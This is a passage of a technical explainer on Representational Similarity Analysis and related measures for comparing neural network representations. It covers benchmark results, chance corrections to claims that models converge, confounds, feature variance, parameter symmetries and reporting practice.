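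*ReSi* also includes other measures that compare matrices of similarities or distances. The table shows their published results for ResNet18, where higher is better and 1 is the maximum:

| Test | RSA | CKA | Distance correlation | Matrix norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Tracks differences in predictions | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| Detects randomized labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
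| Detects reliance on a giveaway feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Detects altered training images | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Orders the layers | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 | −0.33 |

Distance correlation and the matrix norm both start from Euclidean distances, so their results differ because of how they compare the distance matrices. Distance correlation centers the matrices and is unaffected by their overall scale, while the norm subtracts one matrix from the other and keeps the scale. Distance correlation orders the layers almost perfectly, but the norm gets the order partly backward, probably because distances can grow or shrink from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to how the inputs are arranged.

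The overall scale of the representations can also be useful. In the tests on BERT, RSA separated the groups with randomized labels poorly, scoring 0.48, while the matrix norm scored 0.91. Equalizing the scale first, with nothing else changed, lowered the Procrustes score from 0.86 to 0.49. But a cosine measure that ignores scale reached 0.99 on the same test, so scale cannot be the only information that separates the groups.

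These results cover a single version of RSA. Klabunde and colleagues left other inner functions and other preprocessing to future work, so RSA's middling rank in *ReSi* doesn't show how well it would do with, say, Euclidean distances after standardizing the units. The benchmark's right answers are also assumptions. Two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside, and a measure that correctly separated them would then score worse.

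### Correcting for chance, and the claim that networks converge

Broad claims about neural networks can depend on comparing similarity scores across models of different sizes. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that vision and language models had higher similarity scores when the language model was more capable.

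In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and that both properties can raise similarity scores by chance. Width raises measures such as CKA when there are few inputs relative to units. Depth can raise the reported score because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and a high score by chance is more likely with more comparisons. Going from 12 layers in each model to 48 increases the number of comparisons from 144 to 2,304.

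Their correction builds on the usual shuffling test, with at least 200 shuffles. They pool the true score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that only 5% of them exceed. The corrected score is (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

The correction leaves a perfect score at 1. It lowers a raw score of 0.80 to 0.20 if the threshold is 0.75, but only to 0.79 if the threshold is 0.05. When researchers report the best match over layers, they have to apply each shuffle to all the layers and then pick the best match again, because correcting every pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gives inflated scores.

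The correction for width makes little difference to RSA. In simulations with unrelated representations, CKA approached 0.8 as the number of units grew, while RSA stayed near zero. Correlation subtracts the mean of each list of distances, which removes the similarity that all unrelated high-dimensional representations share. But the correction for depth matters as much for RSA as for any other measure, because the largest of many chance scores is above their average even when that average is zero. In the vowel study, for example, choosing the best layer accounted for an estimated 46% of the margin between pre-trained models and single-layer baselines.

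Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test of convergence on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with 204 combinations of a vision and a language model. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
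| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbors that the two models have in common. Its chance level is k/(N − 1), or about 1% here, regardless of the models' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

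The evidence for shared neighbors is strong, but the evidence against global convergence is more mixed, because a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not negligible. All 204 combinations remained significantly more similar than chance under CKA, so the correction affects the claim of a trend, not the claim that some similarity exists.

This test did not include RSA, which would have been informative. CKA depends on the sizes of similarities across all inputs, while the neighbor measure uses only the order of the smallest distances, so they differ in two ways. Gröger and colleagues partly separated these differences by giving CKA a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which makes it depend on the exact distances between close neighbors. The similarity then fell to chance for most combinations. RSA with Spearman correlation would test the remaining case, because it uses the order of all distances.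 If its trend survived the correction, the important difference would be whether a measure uses order or size. If the trend did not survive, the important difference would be whether a measure uses only close neighbors or all inputs.

The shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a set contains ten photographs of each of 100 objects, shuffling all 1,000 photographs freely breaks up the groups and can set the threshold too low. The researcher then has to keep the groups intact while shuffling, for example by moving all ten photographs of an object together.

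### What a paper has to state

Neuroscience research shows the risk of leaving such choices unreported. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* cites a survey of 241 fMRI studies in which almost every study had its own analysis pipeline, and an experiment in which seventy teams analyzed the same data in seventy different ways and reported different results. RSA has fewer steps than an fMRI pipeline, but four inner functions, three kinds of preprocessing and four outer functions already give 48 analyses that a paper could describe as "RSA".

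To reproduce a score, a reader needs to know:

- **The inputs.** The full list, the rule for excluding items, and any grouping. If each row averages several items, the paper should say whether it uses the mean or the median.
- **The activations.** The exact version of the model, the layer and how the researchers picked it, and how they turned the output into rows. For a language model this includes which tokens they averaged, and for a convolutional layer whether they flattened the positions.
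- **The preprocessing, in order.** For centering, this includes which mean the researchers subtracted.
- **The inner function for each system.** Euclidean distances may be squared or not, a Gaussian kernel needs its width, and a Mahalanobis distance needs the source of its covariance matrix.
- **The outer function.** For Kendall's tau, this includes the version. The paper should also confirm that the comparison leaves out the diagonal.
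- **The order of averaging.** Averaging the matrices of ten copies and then computing one score generally gives a different result from averaging ten scores.
- **The reference points.** These include the average score after shuffling, the number of shuffles, and the agreement between copies of the same network.

Numerical precision can also affect the scores. In the vowel study, the pipeline first computed cosine distances in 32-bit precision. Some untrained networks produced patterns that pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine distances of around 0.000001, so rounding errors determined the order of the smallest distances. Switching to 64-bit precision raised one layer's score from 0.794 to 0.891, but the scores in the paper's main results moved by at most 0.0066.

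A complete description can still be short: "We recorded the 512 units of the last hidden layer for the 100 test images listed in the appendix, subtracted each unit's mean over the images, and computed unsquared Euclidean distances in 64-bit precision. We compared the 4,950 distances above the diagonal by Spearman correlation and averaged the scores over ten pairs of networks with different random seeds."

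Such a description makes a score reproducible, but readers also need to know whether the conclusion would hold under other reasonable choices. The vowel researchers twice tried to predict this from a quick check of the data and failed both times, so running the alternatives may be the only way to find out. Researchers can make this easier by publishing their matrices. For 100 inputs, each matrix has only 4,950 distinct distances, and a reader can use them to try any outer function in seconds, but trying another inner function requires the activations.

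## What a high or low score shows about two networks

Suppose two networks have an RSA score of 0.9, and the score stays high after retraining the networks or switching to other reasonable similarity functions. Many researchers would infer from the correlated matrices that the geometries match, and from the matching geometries that the networks represent the same features or compute in the same way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example in which researchers used a match between image networks and the human brain as evidence of how the brain's visual hierarchy arises. The reverse argument would be that a low score is a sign that two networks compute differently.

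Even the first step can fail. Suppose layer A encodes two unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of half the inputs. The first feature accounts for 90% of the variance in the layer's activations and the second for 10%. Layer B encodes only the first feature. For any two inputs, let E be 1 if they differ in the first feature and 0 otherwise, and let H be the same for the second. Up to scale, the squared Euclidean distance is 0.9E + 0.1H in layer A and E in layer B. Over many inputs, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is

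0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.994

The Spearman correlation is 0.894, yet a linear readout can recover the second feature perfectly from layer A and not at all from layer B. Two systems can therefore have a high similarity score even when a feature is completely absent from one of them.

### Different features, similar distances

The second step, inferring shared features from matching geometries, fails when two properties of the inputs vary together. Dujmović and colleagues imagine one system that represents how shiny an object is and another that represents its shape. A light bulb resembles a glossy balloon in both properties and differs from a dog in both. The two systems produce similar matrices for pictures like these, although they respond to different properties. The researchers call this a second-order confound, because the pairwise similarities in one property match those in the other.

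Their simplest simulation used points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depended on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other it depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The first data set had 50 points scattered around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The second had clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centers are 9.9 apart in both data sets, but the cosine between them is 0.25 in the first and exactly 1 in the second. The same two systems therefore produced similarity matrices that correlated strongly for the first data set and weakly for the second.

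Dujmović and colleagues then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. Next, they added a single pixel to every photograph, in a position that indicated its category. They searched for ten positions whose distances from one another on the image had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with the distances between categories in the first network. A second network trained on these marked photographs classified them perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel, which the first network ignored.

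The RSA scores used correlation distance as the inner function and Spearman correlation as the outer one. When both networks saw the marked photographs, their score was about as high as that between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to the first network's distances, and it was also low for unmarked photographs.

Two further studies compared networks with brain recordings. One used recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT) for 3,200 images in eight categories, with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels giving away the category. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT as well as a normally trained network did.

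The other experiment used human fMRI data for the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys. This time, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixels by category instead of by the brain's distances. They put the pixels for animate categories close together, and within those, the pixels for faces. Networks trained on these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained on randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Any property of the pictures that follows the same category tree could therefore produce a similar match.

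These experiments show that a confound can produce a high score, but not that confounds explain any published result, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. A weakness of the brain comparisons is that the monkeys and people had seen the original pictures, while the networks saw pictures with an added patch or pixel. In a real experiment, both systems would have access to the confound, and a brain might use it too.

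According to Dujmović and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend RSA on the grounds that geometry leaves out how information is spread across neurons, which may not matter to the brain regions that read the information. Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but object that geometry also leaves out which properties of the stimuli the system responds to.

Another possible defense is Edelman's proposal that a representation consists of relations among internal states. Two systems with the same geometry would then have the same representation by definition. But the systems in the simulation would share a representation for one set of points and not for another. The definition also weakens the claim that two systems share a representation, since that claim would no longer imply, for example, that both respond to shape.

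The critique applies mainly when both matrices come from complex systems. Dujmović and colleagues see less of a problem when a researcher builds one matrix from an explicit hypothesis, for example that a region's responses reflect image brightness, and compares it with matrices built from rival hypotheses. In an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), they also quote Haxby and colleagues' warning that RSA cannot predict one subject's response to a new stimulus from other subjects' responses to it.

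### Strong and weak features

Low scores can also mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it.

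The researchers then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, with five copies of each. They used Euclidean distance as the inner function and Pearson correlation as the outer one. Two networks that both computed the same two hard features scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. If the scores reflected shared computation, networks trained on the same two features would have scored as the most similar.

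The effect of unequal variance is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two networks encodes one easy and one hard feature, and the easy feature accounts for 80% of the variance. As before, the features are unrelated and each is true of half the inputs, and the analyst compares squared Euclidean distances:

| What the two networks share | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hard feature | 0.06 | 0.20 |
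| Only the easy feature | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In both rows, the networks share one of their two features. The Pearson score for a shared hard feature is 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²), so squaring increases the imbalance. Spearman correlation reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the difference in variance partly to learning order. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be built from different intermediate results. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". When they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. The range of possible intermediate results may also explain why two networks with the same hard features can look dissimilar.

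A feature's frequency in the training data also affected how much variance it took up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. The bias toward easy features had exceptions. In one experiment, ResNet image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color more easily.

Switching the inner function to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results. We would expect this if the layer encodes each feature as a positive or negative value around zero. All patterns would then have about the same length, which would make cosine distance nearly proportional to squared Euclidean distance.

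Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance computed over the inputs, would give the two features equal weight, so both Pearson scores in the table would be 0.5. But it would also amplify every other direction in which the activations vary, including those that don't affect the output. The weak directions that do affect the output can't be identified from the activations alone.

A weak feature can still be essential to what a network does. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activations along the direction that encodes the hard feature, the output for that feature changed and the output for the easy feature stayed the same. Changing the hard feature's output took a smaller shift than changing the easy feature's. *Representation biases: Variance is not always a good proxy for importance* (Lampinen, Chan, Li and Hermann, *eNeuro*, 2026) is a follow-up to this work.

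### One function, many geometries

Two networks can compute the same function and have different geometries. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out when this happens in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies an input x by the weights W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch the hidden activations.

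For example, suppose a network copies two numbers from input to output. It multiplies the first number by q on the way into the hidden layer and divides it by q on the way out. It leaves the second number unchanged. If the four inputs are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the squared distances between hidden patterns are q² along one pair of parallel sides, 1 along the other pair and q² + 1 along the diagonals. Let q be 3 in one network and 1/3 in another. Their squared distances have a Pearson correlation of −0.32, even though the networks give identical outputs for every input.

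Braun and colleagues divided the weights that solve a task as well as possible into four kinds:

| Kind of solution | What it minimizes, besides the error | RSM |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Can vary |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Can vary |
| Minimum representation norm | The hidden activations and the output weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | The weights of both layers | Unique |

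In the copying example, the size of the weights, measured as the sum of their squares, is q² + 1/q² + 2. This is smallest when q is 1, where it equals 4, and it rises to about 11.1 when q is 3 or 1/3. Minimizing this size therefore rules out the stretching. It still allows rotations of the hidden layer, but these don't change the dot products in the RSM.

The first two kinds of solution leave so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without affecting the output. They also moved networks at random among solutions of the same kind and tracked the RSA scores. Scores that involved least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. But the two kinds of minimum-norm solution generally have different RSMs, so comparing one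 with the other gave an imperfect score even when both networks computed the same function.

A network can perform well without being a minimum-norm solution. Braun and colleagues proved that neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs makes the RSM unique. Resistance to noise in the weights does make it unique. Noise in the output weights is multiplied by the hidden activations, and noise in the input weights by the output weights, so keeping the activations and output weights small limits the effect of the noise. A high score between two networks may therefore reflect a shared pressure toward small or robust weights as well as a shared task.

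Nonlinear networks have a similar freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* explains it by writing the RSM of dot products as a sum over hidden units:

S = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ lists unit j's activations for all the inputs. A unit with outgoing weights of zero adds a term to this sum but doesn't affect the output. The paper proves that in ReLU networks, adding such units can push the correlation with almost any reference matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever function the network computes. This generally holds when the number of test inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, as is common with images. For 100 test images, 4,949 extra units are always enough.

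These proofs show which networks are possible, not which ones ordinary training produces. Braun and colleagues found that a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits from small initial weights had an RSM that reflected the task. But ordinary training can produce low scores between networks trained on the same task. *Parameter Symmetries* reports six solutions that two-unit ReLU networks reached when trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families, and RSMs from different families were nearly uncorrelated. The families solve the task with different functions, so in this case the low score does reflect a difference in computation.

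A low score alone is therefore ambiguous. It is better evidence that the networks compute differently if both were trained the same way, with the same pressure toward small weights, and if copies of each network agree closely with one another.

### The same geometry from differently organized units

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, criticize RSA for ignoring how a network divides work among its units. They distinguish decoding (what one can read from the whole population) from encoding (what each neuron responds to).

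They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a training penalty that pushed units to specialize in particular digits. All networks were about 98.5% accurate. The table shows how similar each group was to the ordinary networks, averaged over 20 random seeds:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
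| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last measure differed significantly. It represents each unit by its responses to the inputs, measures the distances between units, and searches for the best match between the two networks' arrangements of units. Like RSA, it compares distances, but it uses the columns of the activation matrix instead of the rows and does not require a known correspondence between columns.

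The RSA result is unsurprising, because a rotation of the activations can turn specialized units into unspecialized ones without changing any Euclidean distance.

More importantly, the reorganized networks also behaved differently on some inputs. On heavily blurred digits, the networks with specialized units were 28.2% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary ones. Units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other. The difference on blurred digits is small, and an RSA that included them might have detected it, but the RSA score for the digits the researchers used did not reveal it.

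Bertram and colleagues also analyzed recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. When they compared the most informative 5% of neurons with the full population, RSA, CKA and several other measures were close to their maximum. A high score may therefore be weak evidence about what most of the neurons do.

### What a linear readout can extract

Despite these problems, geometry does determine how easily a linear readout can extract information. Suppose an analyst trains a readout by ridge regression, which fits the target values y while penalizing large weights. The readout's predictions for the N inputs are

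ŷ = G(G + λI)⁻¹y

where G is the matrix of dot products between activity patterns, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The activations appear only through G. If two layers have the same G, every such readout gives exactly the same predictions from both, even if the layers have different numbers of units. When the readout also includes an unpenalized constant, the Euclidean distances contain all the information needed.

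The result also applies to new inputs, as long as the two layers' matrices agree on those inputs. It requires the distances to match, so a high correlation is not enough, as layers A and B at the start of this section show. Even a perfect Spearman correlation doesn't guarantee the result, since the sizes of the distances could still differ.

The geometry of a network's activations can also affect what another network learns from them. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of an existing network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The variance that a feature takes up therefore helps predict what a later network will learn, even though it's a poor guide to what the original network uses.

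### When a hard task forces networks to align

Another defense of comparing geometries is that a hard enough task may have so few solutions that networks have to solve it in similar ways. Cao and Yamins called this the contravariance principle, and *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of it under certain conditions.

Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one layer's values into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. One theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier one, for every unit that the task requires.

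The argument for ReLU networks depends on the kink in each unit's response at zero. If the next layer uses a unit, that unit's kink affects the next layer's values, and a linear map cannot remove it. The two networks must therefore have their kinks in the same places, so their units match. If a task needs at least m of the d units in a layer, at least m/d of the units match. For example, if a task needs 400 of 512 units, at least 78% match.

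A second theorem extends weak alignment at the final layer backward through the network, layer by layer. It applies to networks without redundant units and fails only for exceptional weight settings, which have zero probability if the weights are spread evenly over all possible values. Yamins and Nayebi note that training does not spread weights evenly, so it is an open question whether trained networks avoid these exceptions.

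Strong alignment does not guarantee a high RSA score. For example, if one network has two copies of a unit and another has only one, the unit counts twice in the first network's squared distances. Yamins and Nayebi divide the RSM into a core that the task determines and a remainder. They acknowledge that the remainder can dominate the score and propose ways to remove it before comparing the networks.

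*Parameter Symmetries* disputes how far the principle applies to large networks. If networks grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, the number of possible solutions may not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi respond that having many more weights than necessary does not mean that most units in a layer are redundant. They add that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. The improvement shows that some added units are useful, but not that most are necessary. Researchers could test whether most are necessary by removing units or training narrower networks, as Yamins and Nayebi suggest.

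The theory also predicts that among networks that perform well, linear regression tracks behavior better than uncorrected RSA does. An earlier study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but according to Yamins and Nayebi, the theory does not apply to many of the networks in that study, which had random weights and performed poorly.

### What other functions can repair

Whichever inner and outer functions are used, the score depends only on the activations for the chosen inputs. Changing the functions can change how much differences in those activations count, but it can't add missing information about the inputs, the network's weights or its later layers.

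| Problem | Can other functions help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Some units have a larger scale | Yes, standardizing the units removes the difference | — |
| One network has duplicate units | Yes, Mahalanobis distance ignores exact copies | Removing the copies first |
| Easy features dominate the distances | Partly, through ranks or Mahalanobis distance | Testing for each feature separately |
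| One network has units with no effect on the output | No, if only activations are available | Checking the outgoing weights |
| The units divide the work differently | Not if the functions ignore rotation | Comparing single units |
| Two properties of the inputs vary together | No, if they produce the same distances | Inputs that separate the properties |
| A layer contains a feature that the network doesn't use | No | Changing the activations and observing the output |

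Mahalanobis distance also fixes the copying example, but it amplifies weak directions and fails when a layer has more units than there are inputs. To ignore unimportant differences, a researcher has to know which ones are unimportant. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA leaves open which mechanism an image network and the brain might share, because different similarity measures can point to different mechanisms.

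Additional experiments can address problems that changing the similarity functions cannot. In the example of shininess and shape, a researcher could show both systems matte balloons and glossy dogs. If one system groups objects by shininess and the other by shape, their matrices will now disagree. To find out whether a network uses a feature, the researcher can shift the activations along the direction that encodes it, as Lampinen and colleagues did, and check whether the output changes.
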